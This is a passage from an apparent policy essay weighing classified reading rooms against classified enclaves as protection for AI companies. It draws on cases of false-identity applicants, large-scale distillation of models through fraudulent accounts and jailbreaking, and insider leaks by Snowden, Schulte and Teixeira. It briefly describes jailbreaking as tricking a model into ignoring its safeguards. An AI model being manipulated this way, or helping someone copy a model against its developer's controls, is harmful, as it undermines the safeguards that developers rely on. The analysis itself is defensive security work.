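Anthropic warned investors about applicants with false identities but did not name a country or describe any loss. North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs in other industries, often to earn money for the state, so a false identity doesn't necessarily mean that an applicant is after AI secrets.

Classified intelligence could greatly help a company screen applicants. An agency may know which stolen names, addresses or bank accounts a foreign service is using, and the company can check its applicants against a list of them without learning how the agency got it. The list would work as a tear line, but sharing it might alert the foreign service if the company suddenly rejected every applicant on it.

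Government vetting would probably keep most such applicants out of a classified enclave, and a private enclave's own vetting might catch some of them. But neither enclave can rely on entry checks alone. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed actors might pressure people after they joined, and a genuine employee with a clean record can still give in to a threat against a relative.

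### Copying a model by questioning it

Someone can copy a model by distillation without breaking in, using only customer accounts and a great many questions. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He wrote in a memorandum that they used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026)).

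Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using fraudulent accounts to access its model Claude. It counted 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic made these counts itself, and it competes with the companies it accused. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which over several months would look like ordinary use by a busy customer.

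OpenAI and Anthropic both told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China on their own platforms, according to ASIS International. Distillation gives the copier a model that imitates the original, but not the original weights. Kratsios warned that such a model could appear to match the original on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that the copier could strip out its security protocols.

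An enclave could stop distillation only if the company stopped selling access to the model and kept it for itself. If each of the 16 million answers was a page long, or about 3 kilobytes, they would total 48 gigabytes. Under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, they would take nearly 14 years to leave the enclave. But the same cap would hold back answers to paying customers.

Classified warnings could help a little. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum commits the government to sharing information and coordinating defences with developers. Axios reported that the subject came up in the two companies' classified briefings to House staff that month. For example, an agency might tell a developer which reseller is buying accounts for a Chinese laboratory. The developer could then close those accounts, but the laboratory could open others and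 would keep the answers it already had.

Congress has considered sanctioning the copiers instead, which would require neither a reading room nor an enclave. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April would create a public list of entities responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them.

### Cleared insiders

The AI companies in these cases lacked government vetting and isolated research networks. Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira passed such vetting and still leaked material from isolated networks while working in classified facilities.

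Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the NSA in Hawaii, copied classified files and gave many of them to journalists, who began publishing them in June 2013. The House intelligence committee later put the number he copied at 1.5 million documents, a figure that others dispute. The NSA did not stop him before he left the country. As an administrator, he had broad access and legitimate reasons to move files, which made the copying look like part of his job.

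The NSA responded by adopting a two-person rule for some administrators' work and planning to cut the number of administrators sharply. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had only partly carried out its reforms and had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access. An AI company could have the same trouble enforcing a rule that only 20 people may copy the weights, because when a training run fails at night, the person who knows how to fix it may not be one of the 20.

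Schulte's theft is the closest parallel to a theft from an AI enclave. As a software developer at the CIA, he helped build hacking tools on a closed network. In 2016, after a dispute at work, managers took away some of his administrative rights, but he could still reach the backups. He copied them and sent them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing the material as Vault 7 in March 2017. The CIA did not notice the theft for almost a year.

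A CIA task force estimated that an insider at the agency took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Rounding the weights of a one-terabyte model to a quarter of their size would shrink it to 250 gigabytes. Except at the low end of the task force's range, he therefore took more data than a thief would need for a working copy of such a model. The air gap did not stop him, and a cap on the network's outgoing line would not have either, because he did not need that line.

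The task force found that developers had shared administrator passwords, that controls on removable drives were ineffective, and that the network did not properly monitor its users' activity. It also found that the developers had put building tools ahead of securing their own systems, a criticism often made of AI companies. The remedies are routine but relevant to AI: separate passwords, blocked drives, logs that administrators cannot alter, and backups guarded as closely as the originals.

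Teixeira was a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance because he maintained the systems that carried intelligence, and he used it to read reports that had nothing to do with his work. He typed out some and photographed others, then posted them to friends on Discord, a chat service. Officials learned of the leak in April 2023, more than a year after he began, when the documents had already spread to other sites.

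The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need. Supervisors told him to stop, but some did not report everything they knew to security officials. Nobody monitored what staff printed, and night-shift workers were sometimes alone for hours. After the leak, the Pentagon ordered closer tracking of Top Secret material, planned electronic detection of phones in its SCIFs, and set up an office for insider threats.

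Classified intelligence about foreign spies would have done little in any of these cases, because no foreign service is publicly known to have directed the three men. The CIA and the Air National Guard already had warning signs from their own staff. Teixeira's supervisors knew roughly what he was doing and failed to act, and an AI developer could likewise fail to act on a good warning from a reading room.

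The draft SL5 standard would address many of these weaknesses, since it requires two people in the room, two people's approval to copy weights, and testing of software before it runs. These rules would have made Schulte's theft much harder. They would help less against someone like Teixeira in an enclave for algorithmic secrets, because a researcher there can read a method on a screen as part of her job and write it down at home.

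### The cases against the two designs

The last two columns of the table are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Case | Loss | Would a classified warning have helped? | Would an enclave have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Technical discussions | Unlikely | Yes, if the forum was inside |
| xAI, 2025 | Access to at least 52 internal models | No | Yes |
| Linwei Ding | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | Possibly, in mid-2022 | Mostly |
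| OpenAI recordings (alleged) | Dozens of conversations | Only if it named him | Only if the meetings were inside |
| False identities | None disclosed | Yes, if the agency knew the identities | Probably, through vetting |
| Distillation | The model's abilities | A little | Not for a model on sale |
| Edward Snowden | NSA documents | No | No, it happened in a classified facility |
| Vault 7 | CIA hacking tools | No | No, it happened in a classified facility |
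| Jack Teixeira | Intelligence reports | No | No, it happened in a classified facility |

Warnings help most when an agency already knows about a particular person or method. They might have exposed false applicants or Ding's job in China, but an agency would find nothing abroad about a lone hacker or a disgruntled employee.

Enclaves protect best against attackers who have to come in over a network. An air gap would have blocked the forum hacker and made xAI's leaked access useless. It would also be the best defence against a foreign intelligence service trying to copy a model's weights from another continent, although there is no public case of this to test it against. Against insiders, an enclave's value depends on staff following tedious security routines every day, which even the NSA and the CIA have failed to ensure.

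Neither a classified reading room nor a classified enclave prevents distillation, because the copier gets the model's outputs as a customer. A developer worried mainly about Chinese companies imitating its models should spend money on detecting fraudulent accounts before building either one.

Clearance rules would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, who weren't citizens. That isn't enough to favour a classified enclave over a private one, because Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira were all citizens whom the government had vetted, and the same rules would exclude the many foreign researchers who steal nothing. Nobody has published how many citizens and non-citizens had similar access and took nothing, so the cases don't show which group is more likely to steal.

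Classification brings much heavier punishment. Ding got less than a year for stealing technology that he hoped to build a company on. Teixeira got 15 years for sharing classified documents to impress his friends, and Schulte got 40, although his sentence also covered images of child sexual abuse. The threat of such sentences did not deter Teixeira or Schulte, who both had clearances, but it might still deter a researcher who is tempted to take a training method to a better-paid job.

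### Thefts that nobody has found

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to be publicly known. The closest cases involve lesser models and people who had received copies legitimately. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. An enclave would not have prevented either leak unless the companies had also stopped handing out copies.

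The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that a design is secure. Snowden's and Schulte's material came to light because they wanted it made public, Teixeira's because his friends passed it on, and Ding's theft because he advertised his new company. A professional spy would have done none of this. The CIA's task force on Vault 7 said that if Schulte had quietly given the files to a foreign state, the agency might never have known. If only one quiet theft in ten is discovered (an invented figure), there are nine undiscovered thefts for each one discovered.

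Claims about hidden thefts are hard to use as evidence. Anonymous insiders told Harris and Harris that states regularly steal leading models' weights. More recently, a researcher turned whistleblower suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*. If these people are right, the table is missing the most important cases, which would probably strengthen the case for enclaves.

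The table's judgements also assume that the thief would not have adapted. Ding uploaded files because uploading was easy. In an enclave he might have given up, or he might have taken photographs, recruited a colleague, or waited until he changed jobs and relied on memory. The table therefore probably somewhat overstates how well enclaves would protect against a patient insider.
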